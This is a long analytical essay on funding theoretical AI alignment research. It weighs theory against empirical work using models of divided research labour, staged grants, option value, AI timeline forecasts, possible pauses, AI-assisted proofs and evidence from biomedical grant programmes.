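If the money for theory could instead raise the chance of empirical success from 60% to 61%, theory would be the better use of it only in the first row. A funder therefore needs more information from a proposal than theory's chance of success.

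The case for the first row is that theory aims at systems on which experiments will no longer give useful feedback. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, points out that little research directly tries to work out how to align superintelligence. If so, theory may cover cases that the rest of the field neglects. But the two agendas can also fail together. If AI arrives sooner than expected, theorists will probably run out of time before experimenters do, and developers who ignore experimental results are unlikely to adopt theoretical ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis also links the two agendas' outcomes, because if minds share concepts, a network's concepts should be easier to read by experiment as well as by theory. The third row therefore seems closer to the truth than the first, at least for abstraction research.

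One successful agenda might not be enough, though. Wentworth's plan needs people who can apply the theory to real models, and an experimental method might need a theorist to show that it will still work on a more capable system. If a solution needs both agendas to succeed, the ranking of the rows reverses, and the best theory to fund is the kind that succeeds in the same circumstances as empirical work.

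### Models of divided research labour

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem: how many researchers should pursue an approach that looks worse than its rival?

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, the more promising method, or guess and build models. If each chemist rationally picks the better method, everybody uses X-rays, and the community is stuck if only model-building would have worked. Kitcher supposed that n people working on a method have a chance p × (1 − e^(−kn)) of success, where p is the chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. With N people in all, the best number to put on the first method is

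n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

and some people should work on the second method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

If the chance of success is at most 60% for experiments and 2% for theory, with 100 researchers and a k of 0.05, the best split under the formula is 84 people on experiments and 16 on theory. This raises the community's chance of success from 59.6%, with everyone on experiments, to 60.2%, a small gain for moving a sixth of the workforce. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher also assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which is the assumption most favourable to theory. If their prospects are independent, the best number of theorists falls from 16 to about 7. With only 60 researchers, the best split under Kitcher's formula has nobody on theory, because each person adds more to the chance of success by working on experiments.

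Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Dividing the labour then makes sense if there are enough people for both methods, but a community too small to get the full benefit of even one should concentrate on the better method.

His most surprising result was that selfish scientists can divide their labour better than high-minded ones. A scientist who wants a prize may choose the less popular method because fewer people would share the credit. But this does not help when that method is a long shot. With the numbers above, a lone theorist would have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for each of 100 experimenters. Scientists who only wanted the prize would all choose experiments, so if a field wants any theorists, somebody has to pay them to take the worse odds.

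Kitcher's model assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, that researchers are interchangeable and that their number is fixed. He called the last assumption unreasonable. Alignment funders know none of the inputs, so they cannot use his formula to calculate how many theorists to support. It is more useful for showing what that number depends on.

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) dropped the assumption that scientists know how promising each approach is. Their simulated scientists move around a grid of 10,201 squares, each standing for an approach to a topic. A square's height represents the importance of what the approach would reveal, and the landscape has two hills. Some scientists move uphill regardless of what others do. Followers prefer squares that others have already visited, and mavericks avoid them.

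Ten independent climbers found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs. Groups of ten followers never found both, and groups of 200 did so only 12% of the time, because followers got stuck on one another's trails. Mavericks did far better than either group and led followers to places they would not have found alone. Adding scientists helped, but once there were about 30 independent climbers, each further ten did little to speed up the search.

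That seems to favour paying for unusual research, but the model makes exploration too easy. In the model, research costs nothing, and a scientist who visits a square always learns whatever is there. A funder's difficulty is that a maverick can spend ten years on an approach and learn little. Other philosophers have challenged the result itself. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the original argument and concluded that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objected that the original model implies everybody should be an explorer, which would leave labour undivided. In her own version, division helps only if scientists can change topic fairly easily and know something about work unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2017),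 in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity helps only when the problems are hard enough.

Alignment surely meets Pöyhönen's condition. It less clearly meets Thoma's, because a researcher who has spent years on natural latents cannot quickly switch to training large models, and few experimenters can follow the proofs. A funder could help by paying for people who connect theory and experiment, for instance by testing a theorist's definitions on small networks.

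Kevin Zollman's models from 2007 and 2010 are about how long a community should keep disagreeing. His motivating case was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. But the study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The theory was right, and two of the researchers who revived it later won a Nobel Prize.

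In the simplest model, one treatment is known to work half the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If everybody switches to the old treatment, nobody learns more about the new one. Communities in which everyone hears from everyone agree sooner but are more often wrong, because one unlucky run of results discourages them all at once. Limited communication and stubbornness each protect against this. With too much of both, however, the community never agrees, and Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable only for a time.

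*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran the simulations with other parameter values, at least 10,000 times for each setting. Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round, and a very small difference between the two options. Otherwise it just slowed learning.

The model may not apply to alignment theory, even though the field has the few researchers and little data that define that narrow range, because each trial in the model cleanly measures the thing in question and a theorist's year of work usually doesn't. It also wouldn't make much sense to stop alignment researchers from talking to one another. A more modest lesson from the ulcer story is that when an influential team gets poor results with an approach, as Google DeepMind's did with sparse autoencoders, a funder might keep someone else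 working on it for a while, in case the problem was how that team used it.

### When money outruns people

In these models, researchers can move between agendas as easily as money. In practice, a funder can quickly double the budget for theory, but not the number of people able to do it.

A small field quickly runs out of good candidates to fund. The 2025 survey's range for full-time work on natural abstractions had a maximum of ten researchers, who would cost $2 million a year if each cost $200,000. For a funder with $100 million a year for AI safety, the 10% share from the square-root example would be $10 million, enough for 50 theorists. Once the good candidates have grants, more money mostly goes to weaker candidates or higher salaries.

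The shortage is worst among people who can supervise others. MATS, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented juniors but too few senior researchers to mentor them, even where organisations had the money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of documents on hiring, reached the same conclusion about technical research. MATS has a stake in the subject because it depends on donations for training programmes, although a shortage of mentors also limits its own growth. The interviews covered AI safety as a whole. The shortage may well be worse in theoretical research, because it has fewer senior people and their approaches differ more.

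Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He says each new researcher with the vision to lead tends to start a new research direction. Colleagues and practical support might make such a person about twice as fast, but adding another visionary doesn't speed up the existing ones. In his deliberately crude model, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so the first success comes 30 years after the first person started, however many people join.

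Soares thought this pattern was healthy, and it also benefits a funder because returns diminish faster within one theorist's agenda than across different agendas. If each of ten agendas had an independent 2% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 18%, about nine times the chance for one. A tenth assistant for the first theorist would surely add less than a tenth agenda. So if Soares is right, a funder should spread theory grants over several directions and pay for modest support in each.

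The calculation in favor of splitting the budget fails if the agendas share a weakness. They might all need more years than remain before advanced AI is built, or all assume that an AI is an agent with a separate goal, which may not be true of real systems. If ten researchers each work on a different theory, there may also be nobody else qualified to find the mistakes in each one. Theorists' failure to build on each other's work may be partly habit. University researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, but a grant that rewards originality gives a theorist little reason to extend somebody else's framework. A funder could test this cheaply by offering grants to check or extend existing results.

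### What a theorist would otherwise do

A theory grant uses a researcher's time as well as a donor's money, so its net benefit depends on what the researcher would have done without it.

Suppose Mira could prove six useful theorems or run eight useful experiments in a year, while Tom could prove one theorem or run five experiments. Mira is better at both, but she gives up only one and a third experiments for each theorem, while Tom gives up five. Her comparative advantage is therefore in theory, so if the field wants theorems, Mira should prove them and Tom should run experiments. But her theorems are worth her time only if each is worth more than one and a third experiments.

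That comparison assumes Mira would otherwise run alignment experiments. If she would go back to number theory, the grant doesn't reduce the number of alignment experiments. If she would join a company and help make AI more capable, the grant may do some good just by keeping her from that work. Many theorists came to alignment because of its abstract questions, and some of them would be mediocre or unhappy engineers. Giving them a theory grant may take little from the field besides money. Giving one to somebody who could lead an empirical team takes much more, because the field lacks leaders. Funders can ask applicants what they would do without the grant. The answers will be somewhat self-serving, but funders can check them against past work and other job offers.

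The organisations that MATS interviewed mostly wanted what it calls Iterators, who quickly carry out experiments within an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years AI would do more of this work, and that Connectors, who create new research paradigms, would become more valuable. This seems to favour theorists, but only those who can find the right question, because AI can take over proofs as well as experiments. The forecast also comes from a small set of interviews. When a reader asked how well its previous report, from 2024, had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't expressly assessed this.

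### Whether funding can enlarge the pool

The obvious reply is that the number of theorists depends on the funding. Few mathematicians will leave a university post for a field in which they might be out of work in a year. Karnofsky expected money to help fields grow and to attract other funders, and he wrote in 2016 that this was part of what a large foundation could achieve before its returns diminished. On this view, a funder who waits for more good applicants before raising the budget may never get them, because potential applicants won't commit to the field until there is more funding.

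The reply is largely right over ten years but much weaker over two. Money can attract newcomers quickly, but someone still has to teach them. Suppose a senior theorist spends 30% of a year on each newcomer, and one newcomer in five becomes as productive as she is. Each success then takes a year and a half of her own research time, so the field loses research at first and makes up the loss only after the new theorist has worked independently for another year and a half.

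Funders can reduce this burden by recruiting people who already know how to supervise. A professor of learning theory or statistical physics who takes up an alignment problem may bring doctoral students who are used to checking one another's proofs. The Alignment Project's grants to researchers in established disciplines could work this way. But the professor may choose the part of the problem that most resembles her old subject, which is how Wentworth thinks the field went wrong.

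Growth can also lower quality. If a funder announces a large budget for theory and has to spend it, many of the first applicants will be good at writing proposals but not necessarily at research. A steadier approach would be to promise a few theorists several years of support, pay for one or two newcomers to work with each, and expand only where a senior researcher wants to keep the newcomers on.

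## Option value, opportunity cost and short timelines

A funder who starts with a few theorists can expand, continue or drop a line of work after learning more about it. Economists call the worth of this choice option value. It matters most for long shots, because the funder will usually want to drop them.

### Paying in stages

Suppose a first stage of theoretical work costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of producing results good enough to justify a second stage costing $5 million. With such results, the second stage succeeds 30% of the time. A funder who commits to both stages at the start spends $5.2 million for a 3% chance of success. A funder who waits for the first-stage results before deciding pays the $5 million only one time in ten, so the expected cost of both stages is $700,000. The chance of success is still 3%, because the second stage would have achieved nothing in the cases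 where the funder stopped.

The saving depends on that last condition. The first stage has to produce a signal the funder can interpret, early enough to leave time for the second stage. Suppose that one project in ten is promising, as before, but the funder sometimes misjudges the first-stage results.

| How the funder decides on the second stage | Expected cost | Chance of success | Cost per expected success |
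|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays for it | $5.2 million | 3% | $173 million |
| Judges every project correctly | $0.7 million | 3% | $23 million |
| Judges 90% of projects correctly | $1.1 million | 2.7% | $41 million |
| Judges 70% of projects correctly | $1.9 million | 2.1% | $90 million |
| Tosses a coin | $2.7 million | 1.5% | $180 million |

Staging is slightly worse than funding every project in full from the start if the funder's judgement is no better than chance, because the funder pays for every first stage and then drops half of the promising projects. But even for a funder who is right only 70% of the time, staging roughly halves the cost of each success.

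How well a funder can judge theoretical work depends on the kind of theory. A proof is only weak evidence that a theory will work on a real model, so a first stage of abstraction research should end with a test in which the theorist predicts which variables in a small neural network the definition should pick out, and somebody else checks. Agent foundations offers fewer tests like this. Much of it consists of definitions, and it may take years to tell whether they were the right ones, so a funder who reviews the work after two years may do little better than chance.

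Staging is also hard on grantees, who face a 90% chance of losing their income. Discussing Open Philanthropy's funding of whole causes in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that shifting money dramatically each time his views changed would be very bad policy, because grantees and other donors could not plan. When he wanted to cut a cause, he preferred to hold its funding steady for a while and then reduce it on a schedule. A funder could do something similar for theorists cheaply. Adding a $100,000 wind-down grant after every failed first stage raises the expected cost in the example from $0.7 million to $0.79 million.

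Unspent money also has option value. In the same article, Karnofsky imagined four ways he might later discover a much better use for billions of dollars, including a large need for work on AI risk. If each had an independent 10% chance of turning up something five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, there was a 34% chance that at least one would. On those rough numbers, a saved dollar was worth at least 1.7 times as much as one given to the charities immediately (0.34 × 5). But this holds only if the funder can spend the savings before the outcome is settled, which is a serious assumption for AI.

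### Keeping a small field alive

A funder can lose the option to expand theoretical research later if nobody is left to do it. MIRI has already closed its agent foundations team. If the remaining theorists found other jobs, their papers would still be available, but much of what they know is not in those papers, such as which definitions they tried and abandoned, and why. These theorists are also most of the people who could judge a new proposal or train a newcomer.

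Ten theorists at $200,000 a year each cost $6 million over three years. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the funder will by then want a much larger theory programme, and that rebuilding the field from nothing would take four years longer than expanding the existing one. The $6 million then buys a 15% chance of a four-year head start. This is worth it if the funder would pay at least $40 million for the head start ($6 million ÷ 0.15), even if the theorists discover nothing in the meantime.

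This argument justifies a small, steady programme but not a large one, because the eleventh theorist adds much less to the field's chance of survival than the first few do. It also assumes that the four-year head start matters, which it does a great deal if AI becomes dangerous in fifteen years, but the head start is useless if that happens in two.

### The deadline

Ten-year projects suffer more from short timelines than two-year projects do. In the simplest model of this, advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already. The time remaining then follows an exponential distribution, and work that takes t years finishes in time with probability

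e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean number of years remaining. The median is shorter, at about 0.69m. The table compares a ten-year theory with two-year empirical work.

| Mean years remaining (m) | Theory finishes in time | Empirical work finishes in time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 90% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 37% | 82% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 14% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 37% | 0.02 |

If the two projects are equally likely to work and cost the same, theory has to be worth 1.5 times as much as the empirical work when m is 20, five times as much when m is 5, and 55 times as much when m is 2.

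Forecasts published in 2026 disagree by decades. The shortest came in response to a November report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of the research AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought that some people were overreacting.

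A much larger panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in April and May when they expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

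Fitting the deadline formula to these dates gives a ratio of about 0.8 for the expert panel. If AI has an even chance of automating white-collar work before 2028, the ratio is about 0.006. So the choice of forecaster changes the relative value of theory more than a hundredfold, which is more than most disagreements about the theory's quality would change it.

The shorter forecasts probably deserve more weight than the panel's. The panel answered before METR's report, and its definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform most professionals in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Its members' recent record is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less.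 But the shorter forecasts are not very stable either. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to acceleration as large as the one they later inferred from the report. Since the model underestimated acceleration by that much, it could also overestimate it.

### What a single date leaves out

A funder who is unsure which forecasters to believe should weigh the whole range of forecasts rather than pick a date in the middle. Suppose m is equally likely to be 2 or 20. The median time remaining is then about 3.6 years. A ten-year theory project finishes in time 31% of the time, compared with 64% for two-year empirical work, a ratio of 0.48. A simple exponential deadline with the same median gives a ratio of only 0.21. The difference comes from the tail of the distribution, as 99% of the theory project's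 chance of finishing in time comes from the cases in which m is 20.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should plan their work jointly, as a portfolio, to allow for that uncertainty. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later and has no fallback. Theoretical research is a reasonable candidate for that fallback.

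Nikola Jurkovic (2026) writes in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or at least a sharp slowdown, within 6 to 12 months. He therefore favours work that could help bring one about in that time, such as lobbying and measuring how far companies have automated their research. He would still have some people work on alignment, especially of the first automated researchers. If he is right, theoretical research that needs ten years could not compete with this work for funding, and hardly any two-year experiments could.

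### Whether delay can be bought back

Theorists reply that the shortage of time is a reason to start immediately, because some research has to happen in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so more people would finish them sooner. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years however many people join. If AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time for the sequential work, even if the field completes all 900 person-years of divisible work in exchange. Soares expects theoretical work to be mostly sequential, because researchers need the right concepts before they can see the next question, and progress may even have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with half-finished concepts.

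The deadline formula supports part of this argument. A delay of d years multiplies the chance of finishing in time by e^(−d/m), whatever the length of the project. If m is 5, a two-year wait reduces that chance by a third for both theory and experiment. But experimenters may be able to recover the lost time by doubling their staff, and theorists can't. Staging has the same drawback. If waiting for the first results delays the second stage by two years, the chance of success falls by a third, though the funder spends about an eighth as much.

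Short timelines make it more urgent to start theoretical work now, if anyone is going to do it, but they also make the work less likely to be worth doing. A 25-year research project has a 29% chance of finishing in time when m is 20 and a 0.7% chance when m is 5. Someone who thinks that the necessary theory will take 25 years and that AI is five years away has reason to support slowing AI down, but little reason to fund the theory.

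It is also unclear how sequential theoretical work is. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called this the factor he was least certain about and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. A commenter on Soares's note objected that dividing research this way assumes somebody knows which sequential work to do. If finding that out depends on experiments, the experiments may have to come first.

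Ord argued mainly for waiting. People are nearsighted about time, he wrote, so early research often addresses the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later, but that work that set the field's direction or enlarged it could be worth ten times as much if done early. He relied on a survey that put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years later, anyone who accepts the shorter forecasts has reached the period for which he advised saving specialist work. His worry about the wrong problem still applies to theory, because theorists cannot yet say which of their definitions matter, but there may be little time left to find out.

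### Betting on the worlds where theory matters

Another reply is that a donor should care about how much a grant changes the outcome, so theory can be a good bet even if AI will probably arrive too soon for it to help. Suppose a grant for experiments does one unit of good no matter when AI arrives, while a theory grant of the same size does nothing if AI arrives within ten years and four units if it arrives later. The theory grant is then the better choice if there is more than a 25% chance that AI takes longer than ten years.

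This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the "four", which models of the question support only modestly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, because fast automation makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Funders looking to prevent a takeover should therefore lean towards medium timelines. But a theory that takes ten years to develop, starting now, would just miss 2035. It would be ready for 2045, but Forethought's estimate of the future's value is lowest in that world, mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to control AI by then. These estimates are uncertain, and funders may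 not share Forethought's political judgements, but they don't strengthen the case for funding theory.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also looked at whether funders who expect AI soon should bet on it coming late. In their model, saving money for worlds where AI comes late was only occasionally the best policy. It required a low current chance of success that would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, a low discount rate, and some further conditions about the cost of influencing developers. Alignment theory might fit the first condition unusually well, since a theory may be nearly useless until it is complete and very valuable afterwards, but this is a guess and not a result of the model.

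Even a funder who wants to bet that AI is far off could hold the money until that is clearer. In the example where m is either 2 or 20, suppose the funder postpones the ten-year theory for three years and pays for it only if AI has not arrived. The chance of finishing in time falls from 31% to 26%, but there is only a 54% chance that the funder has to pay. If the theorists disperse during those three years and rebuilding the field takes another four, the chance of finishing in time falls to 21%. In both cases, waiting still seems to offer a better chance of success per expected dollar.

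The case for waiting to fund long-shot alignment research depends on what the funder would give up by paying now. Waiting is worthwhile only if the money would do some good elsewhere in the meantime, because money still in the bank when a superhuman AI arrives may be worth nothing to anyone worried about alignment.

### If developers pause

A long enough pause in AI development would give almost any slow research time to finish before it is needed. The pauses companies have adopted so far are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days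 before a company could use a new model to improve its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

With m at 5, an extra five months raises a ten-year project's chance of finishing in time only from 13.5% to 14.7%. A five-year pause would raise it to 37%. With m at 2, the same pause would raise it from 0.7% to 8%.

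Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They also said that the world does not have those tools today. But Nick Bostrom (2026), in a working paper on the timing of superintelligence, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

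A donor can treat a long pause in AI development as another scenario in which theory would have time, and weight it by its probability. Theory may be worth more in that scenario than in one where AI simply arrives slowly, because governments that had stopped development would want to know when it was safe to resume, and they might not be able to learn this from experiments on models built before the pause. But a donor who believes this should probably give to the campaign for a pause first, since theory's added value depends on the pause happening.

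### How fast to spend

Short timelines also affect how much a funder should spend on alignment in total. Cook and Corlouer modelled a funder who each year divides money among research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence build up a stock of preparedness, and the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. For a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard alignment problem, the best schedule was to spend about 35% of the funder's capital a year during this decade. For a 2040 median and medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12%, and in most cases it was between 5% and 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

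The model treats all funders as one and assumes that the returns to spending stay constant over time and that spending doesn't affect when AI arrives. It deals poorly with research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. It has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, but sometimes no more. The inputs also date quickly. The estimate of available capital included $17 billion belonging to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed the month after publication. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with short timelines.

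Neither model separates theory from experiments, so a funder can't use either one to set a theory budget. Cook and Corlouer tried making research highly sequential, so that it grew more expensive as results accumulated, and found that the best spending rate went up. But the rate also went up when they made research highly parallel, and they did not explain the sequential result.

Their assumption about diminishing returns is more useful for theory. They guessed that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress. If so, each doubling of the budget cuts what the last dollar achieves by about 38%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 80%. A funder who accepts the case for spending fast will therefore soon be comparing theory with rather mediocre uses of money.

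### Money, researchers and attention

A theory grant uses money, a researcher's time and its reviewers' attention. Each has its own opportunity cost, but people debating whether to fund theory often conflate them.

When safety budgets grow quickly, the opportunity cost of money falls. Forethought doubts that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars on short timelines, because new projects take time to start and new researchers take time to train. If a funder with a fast-growing budget makes a $200,000 theory grant, it may displace only a slightly larger grant to an organisation that already struggles to find people to hire. This weakens the case for waiting in the earlier example, because a funder who postpones theory by three years reduces the chance of success to save money that would have bought little elsewhere.

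The opportunity cost of researchers, by contrast, rises as budgets grow, because more organisations compete for the same few people who can lead a project. In a comment on a 2025 post about theory and timelines, a researcher writing as Charbel-Raphaël argued that if timelines are short, each hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on interpretability, monitoring or policy. He thought short timelines reduced the usefulness of long-term research by roughly a factor of ten. The strength of this argument again depends on what the theorist would do without the grant.

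People tend to overlook the third cost, staff time. Cook and Corlouer observed that funders seemed to lack the capacity to vet proposals, and Karnofsky listed staff time among the costs of a grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy allowed itself to give away up to 5% of its available capital but expected to give much less while its staff were still learning and building their capacity to make grants.

Theory grants are small and hard to understand, so they take a lot of a grant officer's time per dollar given. Suppose an officer works 200 days a year and needs ten days to assess any proposal. The officer can then assess 20 proposals a year, which allows at most $4 million in grants if each is a $200,000 theory grant, or $100 million if each is a $5 million expansion of an existing laboratory. If a day of the officer's time spent elsewhere would do as much good as an extra $20,000, the opportunity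 cost of reviewing one theory grant is $200,000, as much as the grant itself.

A rapidly growing funder, then, will probably run short of attention first and experienced researchers soon after, with money the least limiting constraint. It could partly fix this by giving a block of money to somebody who already understands the field and letting them choose the grantees, though this would lead to more favouritism. Funding projects in stages would also help. An officer who spends one day on each first-stage grant, and saves the ten-day review for the one in ten that reaches the second stage, uses an average of two days per project instead of ten. The first decision will be worse, but a mistake there costs only $200,000.

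### Unfinished theory and AI mathematicians

The calculations so far assume that people have to finish the theory themselves. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI could continue the work. When AI can do alignment research, somebody will have to tell it what to work on, and a half-developed theory can serve as the instructions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. On this argument, partial progress is useful even if AI arrives soon and the field would otherwise have no hope of practical results for decades.

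The replies were mostly about whether anybody would take up the work. Jurkovic pointed out that an AI company's automated researchers will follow its leaders' priorities, so theorists should try to make their agendas credible to those leaders. Wentworth disagreed, because companies sell access to models that are nearly as good as their best, and theorists can direct these themselves. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well. Others doubted that the companies would keep selling access, or leave enough computing power for outsiders, once their models could speed up AI development. Charbel-Raphaël warned that handing a flawed theory to an AI might entrench the theory's mistakes. The most basic difficulty is that the AI doing this work may not be trustworthy. A machine-checked proof removes much of that worry for theorems, but nobody can check in the same way whether a definition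 captures what people care about.

AI systems now prove major theorems, including long-standing conjectures, which can improve the chance that a long theoretical project finishes before the deadline. Suppose that a ten-year theory consists of four years of finding the right definitions and questions and six years of proving things about them. If AI does the proving ten times as fast, the theory takes 4.6 years. With m at 5, the chance of finishing in time rises from 14% to 40%. Making the proofs instantaneous would add only another five percentage points, because the theorists would still need their four years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that extra workers, human or AI, help research only as far as somebody can divide up the work and combine the results. A theorist may also learn within days whether a conjecture is true,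 so a funder can decide on a second stage much sooner.

On balance this favours paying a few people now to pose the problems, and waiting to pay for the proofs. The grants should produce precise definitions, conjectures that an AI could attack, and examples that would show a definition is wrong. A mathematician whose main contribution would be several years of difficult proofs is now a weaker candidate. The case for waiting altogether is that AI may soon be better at posing the problems too, in which case the early grants will have bought little. But the people who learn to pose the problems could also tell whether an AI had posed them badly. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum question from March 2026, raises the further doubt that even AI-assisted theory will be too slow if timelines are short.

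## What research on science funding shows about risky projects

A funder who pays theorists in stages must decide how long to wait before judging their work, and whose judgement to trust. Nobody seems to have studied these decisions in alignment research, but economists have studied them in other sciences, mostly biology and medicine, where there are thousands of grants to compare.

### Patient funding in biology

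In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to target particular genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, within four years had strong evidence that it worked, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later called the decision a big gamble, because NIH would have stopped his funding if the data had come too late.

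Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take more gambles like this when failure harms their careers less. They compared NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist with poor results will struggle to renew it. HHMI appoints a person, usually for five years, and lets them change direction. If it ends someone's appointment, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money. Its first review is also lenient. Investigators who had achieved more were not significantly more likely to pass it, though they were more likely to pass the next one.

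Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to win grants elsewhere, mainly from NIH. After dropping people with no good match in the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, then measured how each group's output changed.

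"Incentives and Creativity" gives preferred estimates that an appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. This suggests that the appointment changed how they worked, because if HHMI had only picked brilliant people, there would be no obvious reason for them to fail more often.

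The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. This suggests that two years is too early for a funder to judge theorists by their impact.

However, HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something remarkable. The investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and doubts that the model would work outside a narrow elite. Most applicants for theory grants are very unlike that elite, because HHMI's panel looked for scientists who had already published a "big hit" without their former supervisor. The study is a reasonable argument for giving an accomplished theorist five years instead of two, but it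 is weak evidence about newcomers.

### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Patient funding helps only those theorists whose proposals pass review. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 proposals, drawn at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or how anyone else had scored them.

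Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant reviewers. Reviewers were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that expertise itself lowered the scores. The likely reason is that experts notice more faults. If a foundation sent theory proposals to theorists and experimental proposals to a general panel, the theory proposals would tend to score worse even if they were equally good. To avoid this, the foundation should have the same reviewers score both kinds, or compare each proposal only with others that the same person has read.

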